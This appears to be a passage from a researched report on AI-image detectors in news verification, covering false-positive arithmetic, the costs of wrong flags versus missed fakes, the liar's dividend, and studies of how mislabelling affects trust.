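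### Agency photographs, anonymous uploads and disputed images

The base rate also depends on where a picture comes from. A news agency usually knows who took a photograph and can ask for the original file, so fakes should be much rarer in its output than on social media. Still, some media outlets published the AI-sharpened picture of the American pilot in Kuwait, and no published count shows how rare fakes are in the news. If one agency photograph in 1,000 were fake, a photograph flagged by Gemini-3.8-Flash would have only a 4% chance of being fake.

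Anonymous uploads in the first hours after an attack probably include many more fakes. Nobody vouches for them, and Gregory points out that some people post conflict footage simply to attract attention and earn money. But these uploads also include pictures by witnesses who have good reasons to hide their names. There is no reliable figure for anonymous uploads either, and any figure would depend on the platform and the hour.

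Images that reach fact-checkers have already made somebody suspicious. Some of the best evidence about them comes from WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts who analyse content suspected of being AI-generated or manipulated (WITNESS, *Our Work on AI*). WITNESS (2026) told Meta's Oversight Board that in about a third of the cases the experts analysed, authentic media had been falsely called AI-generated. It did not give the number of cases.

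This implies that at most about two thirds of the force's cases were fakes. The true share is probably lower, because some cases end without a conclusion. If two thirds were fake, a picture flagged by a detector with the visual detectors' average rates would have an 83% chance of being fake. A flag is therefore much more likely to be right about a picture that independent fact-checkers already doubt than about one picked at random from an agency's website.

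But the error rates from *WildAIGC-Bench* may not apply to the force's material, much of which is audio and video. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video used as evidence in a legal case against protesters in Georgia. A detection tool flagged it as AI because someone had blurred parts of the picture and drawn a red circle around a key area. The force's experts recognised these as ordinary editing. Other files were recordings of a screen showing CCTV footage. Many detectors are also built to analyse faces, so they are of little use for footage of explosions or fires.

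Wojciak and anlen, who both work at WITNESS, also write that the mislabelling of authentic content is rising faster than AI manipulation, but they give no numbers. If they are right, the base rate of fakes among disputed items is falling even as the total number of fakes grows.

Suspicion raises the base rate of fakes among the images people check only if people are more suspicious of fakes than of authentic images. Opposition accounts rejected the photograph of graves at Minab because Iran's foreign minister had posted it. When people distrust an image because of who posted it, they may run many authentic pictures through a detector.

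### One flag among 500 photographs

A major event produces hundreds or thousands of photographs, and people can run all of them through a detector. If a detector has a 2% false positive rate, it will flag an average of ten out of 500 authentic photographs. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.98^500, which is more than 99.99%. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 39%.

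Anyone who wants to discredit the event can post a screenshot of just one of those flags and leave out the 490 or so photographs that the detector accepted. The screenshot then provides almost no evidence about whether the event was staged, because a determined person could have found a flag whether all the photographs were authentic or some were fake. The chance of seeing such a screenshot is close to 100% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

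The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since photographs by one person may share a camera and export settings. If the 500 photographs came in 25 groups of 20, and the detector flagged or accepted each group as a whole, the average would still be ten wrong flags, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 40%. Each error would affect 20 pictures at once, though, and 20 flagged pictures from one photographer may look like proof of systematic fakery.

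Someone who wants a wrong flag can also check several copies of the same photograph, since each crop, screenshot or resaved file gives another chance of a wrong result. In 2023, the detector AI or Not flagged one copy of the photograph of a burned body in Israel and accepted another.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the detector's website has daily limits and its terms forbid bulk checking by software. These rules make it harder for one person to search hundreds of photographs for a false positive. But 500 people could still check one photograph each, and a single false positive among them could go viral.

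Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google's checks handle more than a million requests a day. If 5% of a million files checked in a day carried the watermark, and the watermark reader had the 99.72% recall and 0.1% false positive rate from Google's test of its partner version, it would correctly flag 49,860 files and wrongly flag 950 each day. About 98% of its flags would be right. If Gemini-3.8-Flash judged the same number of pictures by appearance, and 5% were fake, it would correctly flag 30,000 and wrongly flag about 15,000.

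The real numbers for Google's service could be better or worse. Rijo notes that the launch documents include no accuracy rates, although the website's FAQ says that in "very rare cases" the system can flag content that nobody watermarked. The FAQ also advises people to collect more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

### Trying five tools

Many people who follow that advice will try another detector, which can make a wrong flag easier to find. In the NewsGuard audit by Blachez and colleagues, the five tools wrongly flagged 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of the 15 authentic photographs. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five accept an authentic photograph is

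0.6 × 0.8 × 0.933 × 1 × 1 = 0.448

so someone who tries all five has about a 55% chance of getting at least one wrong flag.

The 55% estimate would fall to 40% if the tools' mistakes overlapped as much as possible and rise to 67% if they never overlapped. NewsGuard did not publish which photographs each tool flagged, so the actual overlap is unknown. The estimate is also probably a little low because Hive and Sightengine had perfect scores. If each had a true false positive rate of 5%, the estimate would be 60%.

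The same calculation for the ten visual detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench* gives a 72% chance that at least one flags a given authentic news photograph, again assuming the detectors' errors are independent. Most people would not install ten research programs to check one picture, but a motivated group could.

A platform has a similar problem if it flags an image whenever either of two detectors does. If adding a visual detector raised Gemini-3.8-Flash's true-positive and false-positive rates by nine percentage points each, roughly the median increase in the benchmark, the likelihood ratio would fall from 38 to under 7. At a 5% base rate, the chance that a flagged image is fake would fall from 67% to about 26%.

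### When two tools agree

Requiring both tools to flag an image is safer, but the benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as Gemini-3.8-Flash and its errors are independent. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the image is fake by 38, so at a 5% base rate, the chance of a fake is 67% after one flag and about 99% after two. If the second detector always gives the same answer as the first, the chance stays at 67%.

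Yu and colleagues' results show that detectors share many errors, at least when they miss fakes. All ten visual detectors missed the same 94 of the 600 fakes, compared with about 23 expected if their misses had been independent. The overlap was even greater among the eight general-purpose models, which all missed the same 89 fakes, compared with an expected one or two. Some fakes are harder to detect than others, and detectors may also have learned from similar data.

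The benchmark does not show how often two detectors flag the same authentic photograph. Some overlap is likely, since unusual compression could mislead several detectors at once.

The calculation should therefore use the rate at which the second tool flags authentic images that the first tool has already wrongly flagged, not the second tool's overall false positive rate. Suppose the second tool flags half of those authentic images, because both tools react to compression, and 80% of the fakes that the first tool caught. Its agreement then multiplies the odds of a fake by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. At a 5% base rate, the chance of a fake rises from 67% to 76%, far short of 99%.

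A second detector is likely to add more evidence if it is a different kind from the first. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every visual detector missed. That rate of 48% is somewhat below its 60% recall on all fakes, so even these two kinds of detector were not fully independent. If a chatbot searches the web and finds a screenshot of the first detector's verdict, it may simply repeat that verdict, and the second flag then adds no new evidence.

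Results from tools that accept an image matter too, but people who post a single screenshot usually leave them out. In the NewsGuard audit, ScamAI flagged 80% of the heavily edited pictures and 40% of the authentic ones, so its flag doubles the odds of a heavy edit. AI or Not flagged all 15 heavily edited pictures and only one authentic picture. If AI or Not's true miss rate is 5% and the two tools' errors are independent, a picture that ScamAI flags and AI or Not accepts has about a ninth of its original odds of being heavily edited. For a picture that started with a 5% chance of being heavily edited, the chance would be nearly 10% based on the ScamAI flag alone, but about 0.6% based on both results.

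## Who pays for a wrong flag, and who pays for a missed fake?

A wrong flag and a missed fake usually hurt different people. When a detector flags an authentic photograph of a killing, most of the harm falls on the victims, the photographer and anyone who needs the picture as evidence. A fake that the detector misses mostly harms the people who believe and act on it, and anyone falsely accused because of it. Which error is worse depends mainly on how quickly people will act on the picture and whether other evidence of the event exists.

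### What a wrong flag costs

The people whose suffering an image records often have the most to lose and the least chance to respond. anlen and Alimardani argue that atrocities become easier to deny when audiences can't tell authentic evidence from manipulated evidence. They note that the Iranian authorities imposed a near-total internet shutdown on 28 February 2026, which left connectivity at 1% of its ordinary level, so most Iranians who could have confirmed a photograph of a bombed street couldn't join the argument about it. A correction can repair the historical record even years later, but if the picture might have brought help or stopped further attacks, the correction has to come within hours or days.

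A wrong flag exposes photographers and witnesses to accusations of forgery. A professional can often answer by producing the original file, preferably within a day or two, while people are still sharing the accusation. This worked for Paul Hansen with "Gaza Burial", but Erfan Kouchari expected it to fail with his pictures of Niloofar Square. Anonymous witnesses are in a worse position because the original file may record when and where they stood and which phone they used. Releasing it could identify them, so some will reasonably prefer to leave the accusation unanswered.

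A newsroom that has published an authentic picture can usually defend it, because its editors know the photographer and can get the original. The New York Times answered the accusation against its Tehran crowd photograph within two days, but anlen and Alimardani judge that the false analysis had reached a far larger audience than any correction would.

A wrong flag before publication may do more damage. If an editor quietly drops an authentic picture because of a detector's score, readers never learn that it existed and nobody outside the newsroom can ask for a correction. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) predicted a related problem, that news organisations would hesitate to report real and disturbing events quickly for fear that the evidence was fake.

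There is little evidence about how wrong flags affect investigators and courts. A wrong flag could lead an investigator to abandon a good lead, or give a lawyer grounds to challenge an authentic video. Courts have time to obtain the original file and hear from experts, so they can often correct the error before a verdict. Investigators have less time, because security cameras record over old footage, workers clear rubble and witnesses leave. A correction a month later may restore trust in the video, but not recover the other evidence investigators would have collected if they had believed it.

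The public loses accurate information about something it may have to judge. A correction helps a voter only if it comes before the vote. On a longer-running issue, such as whether to support a war, a correction can still help a week later if it reaches the people who saw the flag.

### The liar's dividend

A wrong flag can also benefit someone. Chesney and Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing true evidence as fake, which the public finds plausible because it knows convincing fakes exist. They expected the dividend to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so campaigns warning about fakes could also help liars. They also expected authoritarian leaders to benefit, because people who no longer trust what they see and hear may defer to whoever is most prominent.

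Researchers later tested the basic idea behind these predictions in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four politicians, chosen at random, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none was still in office or running for it. Participants read a text account of the remark, except in two of the experiments, where some watched a video instead.

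In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others saw an invented one dismissing the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then rated whether they would support the politician, defend them against critics, vote for them and donate money. The researchers combined the four answers into one measure of support.

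The two experiments that used both text and video had the same design. The table shows how much each statement raised support, in standard deviations, compared with no reply.

| Statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is hard to know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

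(Text in quotation marks in the table is paraphrased.) The effects on text stories were large enough to matter in politics. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read the story without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a claim that the story was misinformation. The claims also worked on supporters of the other party.

It is less clear that politicians gain much by mentioning fake news. Another experiment, with 2,996 participants, compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did, but by only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

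The researchers also found mixed evidence that the claims changed what people believed. When they asked directly whether the politician had really made the remark, 44% of participants who saw no reply believed it, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a reply claiming it was misinformation. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no significant drop in belief. Some participants may have accepted that the remark was real and still rewarded the politician for fighting back.

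In one experiment, the gain in support disappeared among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. That is encouraging, but the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check, and barely significant. The fact-check also appeared immediately after the claim, to people taking a survey, and fact-checkers rarely reach the same audience that quickly.

The difference between text and video suggests that recordings were hard to deny. I would not rely on this today, though the report's evidence includes no newer test.

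The experiments ended in November 2022, before AI video became common and convincing. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the 2022 repeat, the only experiment in which a claim worked against video. Growing awareness may explain that result, and the researchers give the recent midterm elections as another possible explanation. The wording also differed, because the politician denied the story in the text version but alleged a deepfake in the video version.

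None of the experiments used still photographs or pictures of violence. Most viewers of a picture of an air strike in a foreign city know nothing about the people in it and have little to check it against. A claim of fakery could therefore be more persuasive for such a picture than for a politician's offensive remark, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Does a detector's verdict make a denial stronger?

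Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Participants in the five experiments saw a politician's words but no detector result. An experiment could show the same authentic war photograph to three groups. The first would see only the photograph, the second would also see a claim that it is fake, and the third would see that claim with a detector's score. A fourth group could see the score followed by a correction. The difference between the second and third groups would measure how much the score added to the effect of the claim.

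There are good reasons to expect some effect. A detector appears to have no stake in the answer, unlike a politician who denies a scandal. Any stranger can post the score, so the accused person doesn't have to speak. anlen and Alimardani distinguish calling an image AI from presenting what looks like scientific proof, and argue that the second tactic succeeds because most people don't know how forensic tools work.

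But they also write that the false heatmaps of Niloofar Square only had to confirm what audiences already suspected. If so, many of the people who shared the heatmaps would have rejected the photographs anyway. Opposition accounts rejected the picture of the graves at Minab without citing any tool. View counts for a screenshot of a detector's result don't measure how many people changed their minds because of it.

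A detector's verdict probably has more influence on people who have not yet decided whether to trust the source. The claim that such a verdict makes a denial much stronger is plausible, but no experiment has tested it yet.

### Two missed fakes

In May 2023 an AI-generated picture that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. There had been no explosion, but US share prices fell briefly, according to Roy, Imanpour and colleagues (2026) in *Findings of the Counter Turing Test*. A correction could help prices recover, but it could not reverse trades for anyone who had sold at the lower price. To prevent that loss, the correction would have had to come within minutes, or before the picture spread.

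The fakes that followed the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, were different because they depicted a real event. US forces seized him in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and at first there were no pictures. The investigator Tal Hagin told Euronews (2026) that people uploaded AI-generated images to fill the gap.

One fake image came from an X user in Spain who goes by Ian Weber and had fewer than 100 followers. He told AFP, in an interview published in The Daily Tribune's *Never expected this*, that he had asked Google's image generator for a grainy photograph of Maduro detained by American forces. He cropped out the visible Gemini mark and posted the picture within 20 minutes of Donald Trump's announcement. It drew millions of views. Some users who asked Grok to check it got replies calling it authentic. Gemini detected a SynthID watermark, which helped AFP and other agencies debunk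 it quickly.

A different fake, showing Maduro in handcuffs and a bloody shirt, circulated among professional photo agencies. Polaris sent it to its partner agency ddp without an AI label, and the Funke group's newspaper Berliner Morgenpost published it. According to Ground News' *Viral Image of Nicolás Maduro Being Led Away From Plane Isn’t Real* (2026), Funke's editors removed the picture after a note from AFP, published a correction and apologised to readers. The agencies ddp and laif also withdrew it. By 9 January, Polaris had not explained where the picture came from.

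Particle.news' *Photo Agencies Retract AI-Generated Image of Maduro After Forensic Review* summarises AFP's evidence. The verification tool InVID WeVerify gave an 84% likelihood that AI had generated the picture, and Google's Backstory tool also found strong evidence of manipulation. In the picture, a soldier was missing a little finger, Maduro's forehead scar was exaggerated, and his shirt was soaked in blood while the undershirt was mostly clean. These details were useful because a high score alone would not have been enough. Hive gave a higher score to the authentic video of Netanyahu in a café, although scores from different tools are not directly comparable.

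Readers of the Berliner Morgenpost were right to believe that US forces had captured Maduro, but the blood in the fake misled them about his condition by suggesting a serious injury. This is harmful, particularly if people are arguing about how soldiers treated a prisoner, but less so than a picture that invents an attack. Authentic pictures can also replace a fake of a real event fairly soon. Trump posted a picture that he said showed Maduro blindfolded aboard a US naval ship, in different clothes, as The Star's *Never expected this* (2026) noted.

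The damage to the photo trade may last longer. Editors trust agency pictures partly because they assume someone earlier in the chain has checked them. In another case, AI-manipulated pictures from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, reached the German magazine Der Spiegel through the French agency Abaca Press and several other suppliers. DW reports that many photo agencies then blocked SalamPix or told their customers to remove its pictures. This was a sensible precaution, but it would also have removed any authentic SalamPix pictures, so a missed fake can lead to the same loss as a wrong flag.

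Debunking a missed fake does not always stop it from spreading, either. In January, a Colombian fact-checking site debunked an AI-generated picture of Maduro in a prison cell. Annie Lab (2026) found that several Taiwanese news outlets published the picture in March, with a story about Maduro shouting in the night.

### When each error is worse

The best argument that wrong flags are worse than missed fakes is that they can lead a newsroom to discard evidence nobody can replace. If it rejects the only authentic photograph of a killing, there may be no other way to show that the killing took place. The error also helps whoever was responsible, and that person has a reason to keep repeating that the photograph is fake.

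But major events often leave other evidence, which weakens the argument. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video appeared of him kicking a tail light off a federal vehicle 11 days before his death. Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* reports that many social media users called it AI-generated without any basis. Longer footage from the same day, posted well before his death, supported the video's authenticity, so investigators would have had little trouble verifying it.

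Other footage of an event can help show that a flagged image is real, but it does less to keep the public from being misled. People shared the false heatmaps of the Niloofar Square image even though a second photographer had also recorded the victims. An investigator can look for footage from another angle, but most people who see a detector's score while scrolling will not.

The main argument that missed fakes are worse than wrong flags is that a fake can cause panic or violence before anyone checks it. Chesney and Citron imagined riots set off by a fake video of a police officer shooting an unarmed person, and an attack provoked by a fake video of American soldiers killing civilians. The real hoaxes they cite, including a Russian campaign that invented a chemical disaster in Louisiana, did limited harm because the facts were easy to check. But the Russian campaign had little convincing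 evidence, and a good AI-generated video might have made it more dangerous.

An accusation of fakery can also contribute to violence. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup. If the video was authentic, the false accusation had consequences as serious as those people usually fear from fakes.

On balance, a missed fake is worse when it invents an event and people are likely to do something irreversible within minutes or hours, as with a fake picture of an explosion in a crowded city. A wrong flag is worse when few people recorded the event, witnesses cannot safely speak and someone powerful wants to deny it, as often happens after a massacre or a killing in custody, especially during an internet shutdown. Either error is usually easier to repair when the event is well documented, as the attempt to kill Trump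 was.

Which error does more harm can change over time for the same picture. In the first half hour after a reported explosion, a fake could cause a stampede, so missing it may be the greater danger. A month later the risk of panic has passed, but investigators may still need the picture to establish who was responsible, so wrongly rejecting it would do more harm.

Sometimes a wrong flag and a missed fake could both do serious harm. Suppose the only video of an alleged police killing appears during a riot. More people may die that night if the video is fake and people believe it, but the police may escape responsibility for the killing if it is real and a detector flags it. Neither error is clearly worse, and a correction the next morning could come too late to prevent the harm from either.

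## Do wrong flags make people stop trusting labels?

Experiments show that a wrong label makes people believe the labelled item slightly less, but there is little sign that this doubt spreads to other genuine pictures. It is less clear whether wrong flags also destroy trust in labels. Most people predict that they would, but participants in a large experiment could hardly tell that real photographs had been wrongly labelled.

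### Belief in the flagged item

Psychologists call it the "tainted truth effect" when a misplaced warning leads people to reject accurate information. In April 2017, researchers showed 434 American adults a four-minute video of speeches in Congress, followed by a news article about the speeches. Some participants read an accurate article and then saw a warning that parts of it were inaccurate. Everyone then took a 20-question test on the video.

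People who read the accurate article without a warning answered between 72% and 76% of the questions correctly. The false warning lowered scores by about eight percentage points on nine of the questions and by about five points on the other eleven, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. The warning cancelled only part of the benefit of reading accurate news, since warned readers still scored higher than people who had read a vague article with none of the details (59%).

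Unlike that warning, which marked the article as wrong, an AI label describes only how something was made. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested such labels on nearly 2,000 Americans, who each saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. In one group, half of the human-written headlines were falsely labelled as AI-generated. On a six-point scale of perceived accuracy or willingness to share, these headlines scored 0.12 points lower than the unlabelled human-written headlines in the same group, and 0.18 points lower than human-written headlines in a group that saw no labels. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines. A "false" label lowered the scores of false headlines by 0.56 points, so participants did not treat "AI" as meaning "false".

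Most of these experiments recruit volunteers from survey websites, who may not react like the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a probability sample of UK adults, and also found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of wrong labels on real photographs. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union judged 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had human-made pictures and half had AI-generated ones, and each half had six posts with true claims and six with false ones. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on every AI picture. A third group saw the label wrongly placed on four of the 12 human-made pictures and missing from four of the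 12 AI pictures.

For posts with human-made pictures, the group with wrong labels judged the claims about as accurately as the group with correct labels. Belief in the true claims fell, as expected, but the drop was too small to rule out chance.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because each person saw only two wrongly labelled pictures among the six that illustrated true claims with human-made images. If a wrong label had made an extra 9% of people reject a post, the average for all six posts would have fallen by only three percentage points. But the effect of missing labels on AI pictures was diluted in the same way, and the experiment still detected it. A wrong label on a real photograph may therefore change fewer minds than a missing label on an AI picture.

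The participants also judged the claim rather than the picture. One post paired an Associated Press photograph with the question of whether anyone had tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington. A person could decide the photograph was synthetic and still believe the ballots had burned. Doubt about a picture of a massacre would probably carry over to the event more easily, because the photograph may be most of the evidence.

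Political accusations can have a similar effect to platform labels. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) wrongly attached misinformation and deepfake labels to an authentic political speech and questioned people in two waves to look for longer-term effects. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite the study as evidence that maliciously assigned labels can make authentic content less credible.

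### Does the doubt spread to other pictures?

The experiments mostly suggest that one wrong flag does not make people suspicious of everything. If it did, the total harm could be far greater than the loss of belief in one photograph. In the 2017 study, the false warning made the article seem less credible, but ratings of the video did not fall. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in how people rated unlabelled headlines or in their trust in news and journalists.

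Labelling some AI pictures can make unlabelled pictures more believable. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with authentic news photographs and six with pictern that AI had made or altered. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI pictures. The labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057. When the researchers analysed the unlabelled authentic and AI pictures separately, the increase was significant only for the authentic photographs, but the study was too small to establish that the effect differed between the two.

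A likely explanation is that people assume somebody has checked the unlabelled pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that the same effect can mislead people. Participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made photographs.

The German experiment did not put labels on any authentic photographs, so it cannot show what happens when people discover that a label is wrong. They might become less willing to trust unlabelled pictures. General publicity about fakes seems to make people more suspicious, since earlier research cited by Altay and Gilardi found that informing people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that any video was fake, even a real one. News coverage of a detector's mistake might have a similar effect, but that is a guess.

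Many people already doubt real photographs without any flag. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. When the article carried its original agency photograph, 47% of readers later said the picture was AI-generated. Adding the photographer's credit reduced this only to 43%. Readers had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing. 46% gave the same answer about an unlabelled AI copy of the photograph.

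Readers who thought the picture was synthetic were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for the site's newsletter, and they rated the site lower, even when the photograph was authentic. Suspecting a picture may damage readers' opinion of the outlet that published it, or people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect its pictures.

Adena and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by using a disclosure label that had been shown to a random subset of readers of the version with the AI picture. The label made those readers more likely to call the picture AI-generated. The analysis suggested that this belief lowered the site's perceived quality, but the estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to show whether the belief changed those. The label was also correct, so the effect of a wrong flag on a newspaper's reputation remains an inference.

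### Trust in the labels themselves

Höltervennhoff and colleagues began with five online focus groups totalling 18 participants. After the researchers explained that labels can be wrong in both directions, many participants said that seeing errors would make them lose confidence. Some could accept an occasional mistake, but one thought there had to be "like zero error". A few had not realised that a real photograph could get an AI label. One group worried that wrong labels on historic photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust. The participants still favoured labelling after this discussion.

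In the survey, most people who had seen labels also expected users to lose trust after noticing errors, even rare ones. But the same people were bad at noticing errors. The researchers asked them afterwards whether they thought some labels had been wrong.

| Impression after the task | Group with only correct labels | Group with a third of pictures mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI-generated pictures had no label | 67.3% | 72% |
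| Some human-made pictures had an AI label | 48.9% | 52.8% |

Nearly half of the people who saw only correct labels thought they had seen a real picture wrongly labelled. The share was about four points higher among people who saw actual errors, a difference that could easily be chance with roughly 450 people in each group. Being asked the question may have given people the idea. Still, the answers suggest that suspicion of labels depends much more on what people already believe than on how often the labels they see are wrong.

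People also continued to act on unreliable labels. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, labels lowered ratings of AI-written headlines by 0.20 points in the group where half of the human-written headlines were mislabelled, and by 0.14 points in a group where some labels were missing but none was wrong. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that wrong labels weakened the effect of correct ones. Support for labelling did not differ between the groups.

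A lasting loss of trust would require people to find out about errors and remember them, and these experiments lasted only a few minutes. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on using AI simulations to improve experiments before running them, describes a design in which all participants imagine a platform that labels AI content automatically. Half are also told that its detector misses some AI content and wrongly labels some human-made content. Both groups then judge the same four posts. This would measure the effect of knowing that labels are fallible. But because the message mentions both kinds of error together, the design could not show whether wrong flags or missed fakes reduce trust more.

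Some evidence suggests that people want to know how reliable a detector is before they rely on it. In *Unspectacular Feed*, 15 viewers examined posts about the US-Iran conflict alongside results from an AI-image detector. The viewers found the results informative but questioned their reliability.

### What alarm research adds

Engineers and psychologists studied false alarms long before anyone studied AI labels. They distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, carrying on when it is silent. With image labels, compliance would mean doubting a labelled picture and reliance accepting an unlabelled one. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance, and missed dangers to reduce only reliance.

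In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students perform a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for faults in a system. When the aid missed faults, the students mainly became less willing to assume that all was well when it was silent. When it gave false alarms, they trusted its silence less and also responded less to its alarms, and their overall performance suffered more. If image labels work the same way, frequent wrong flags would make people ignore correct labels and stop trusting the absence of a label.

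Studies of tornado warnings have tested the effect of false alarms outside the laboratory, but their results conflict. In 2009 Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different false alarm records. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. This fits the common idea that people stop taking shelter after too many false alarms.

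Ten years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they would protect themselves. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents had a poor idea of the share in their county and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. The earlier study counted casualties and this one asked people about their behaviour, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But if people do not know how often warnings are wrong, it is unclear how false alarms would lead to more deaths.

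The same problem is worse for image labels. A student watching a gauge soon discovers that nothing has failed, and a family in a shelter can usually tell that no tornado has come, but someone who scrolls past a labelled photograph of an air strike almost never learns whether the label was right. The laboratory result therefore probably overstates how quickly wrong labels would lose their influence. If people never catch the errors, the labels can go on discrediting photographers' authentic pictures.

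People also have more reason to put up with false tornado warnings than with false labels, because ignoring a correct tornado warning can be fatal, while ignoring a label on a picture usually has no consequences for the viewer. Unlike with tornadoes, people may have political reasons to want a picture to be real or fake, and can then accept the labels that suit them and dismiss the rest.

### Does a correction restore belief?

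None of the experiments above put an AI label on a real photograph, withdrew the label and then measured belief again. The closest evidence, from research on correcting other kinds of false information, suggests that a correction would undo only part of the damage.

A wrong flag is itself misinformation, so withdrawing it resembles warning people that something they read earlier was false. A review of 25 studies found that such warnings removed, on average, about half of the misinformation's effect on memory. Experiments on accusations of political misconduct show that a false accusation can keep influencing people's judgments after they learn it is untrue.

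Whether the false claim is flattering or damaging may also matter. In three experiments about politicians, people overcorrected after learning that a flattering story was false, and ended up with a lower opinion of the politician. The researchers contrasted this with damaging stories that are false, for which people tend to correct too little. An accusation of forgery is damaging, so some suspicion of the photographer would probably remain after a correction.

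In one experiment on false news articles with warnings, people knew that the articles were false when they saw the warnings, but two weeks later many believed them again. People might forget a wrong flag on an authentic picture in the same way, and then believe the picture. But they might also forget the correction, and someone who remembers only that there was "something wrong" with a photograph is worse off than someone who never saw the flag.

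Explaining a label may work better than withdrawing it when AI played a small part. In a second experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style. With that definition, the label no longer had a significant effect. Without a definition, people reacted much as they did when told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. A short explanation could protect a photograph whose owner had used AI to remove some dust. It would not help a photograph that no AI tool had touched, because the label would be false.

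Publicly correcting a wrong label helps restore belief in the photograph, but it also shows people that the labels can be wrong, which may reduce trust in the labelling system in the short term. If a platform quietly leaves the label in place, fewer people learn of the mistake, but belief in the photograph suffers. The short-term loss of trust is a poor reason to hide mistakes, since a platform that users catch concealing one would probably lose more. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms address mislabelling openly and let people appeal, but they did not test whether this preserves trust.

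### One famous error or many obscure ones

*Show, Don't TELL* (2026), a paper on detectors of AI-written text, argues that one visible failure can damage trust far more than many correct verdicts can rebuild. Its example is a detector that flagged the US Constitution as AI-written. The paper also suggests that users might have been more forgiving if the tool had explained that it recognised the text, which an AI model could have memorised. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper does not measure either effect.

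Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw an algorithm make a wrong prediction lost confidence in it more quickly than people who saw a human forecaster make the same mistake. This suggests that a single error can reduce trust, but the study does not compare one famous error with many obscure ones.

One wrong label on a famous picture is likely to hurt a system's reputation more than many wrong labels on obscure ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform wrongly labels 1,000 obscure photographs and 500 people see each one. If one viewer in 100 knows that the picture is real, 5,000 people notice a mistake. A wrong label on a picture that everyone recognises could reach ten million people who all know, or soon hear, that it is wrong. Meta made this kind of error when it labelled the photograph of Trump's raised fist.

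Yet the 1,000 errors on obscure pictures could do more harm to belief in authentic pictures. They mislead up to 495,000 viewers who have no reason to question the label, and nobody is likely to correct the errors. A mistake about the famous photograph is easier to correct because people will defend the photograph, other pictures show the same scene, and reporters will cover the mistake. A company that worries mainly about its reputation therefore has an incentive to check famous pictures carefully and neglect the rest.

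It is also unclear how much trust a famous error destroys. Some people who shared screenshots of Meta's label may have already distrusted the company. Measuring the loss of trust would require surveying the same people before and after such an error, and no study of image labels seems to have done this.

### Unlabelled fakes cost trust too

A platform could avoid wrong flags by labelling nothing, but users would object to that too. When Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked whether unlabelled AI pictures or wrongly labelled real ones were worse, 47.5% of participants considered them equally bad, 33.6% chose the unlabelled AI pictures, and 17.4% chose the wrongly labelled real ones. Half of the focus group participants were also more concerned about missed fakes, and a few reasoned that a wrong label on a real photograph is easier to correct because other pictures of the event may exist. However,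 the correction may come long after the accusation has spread, as with the burned body in Israel or the graves at Minab.

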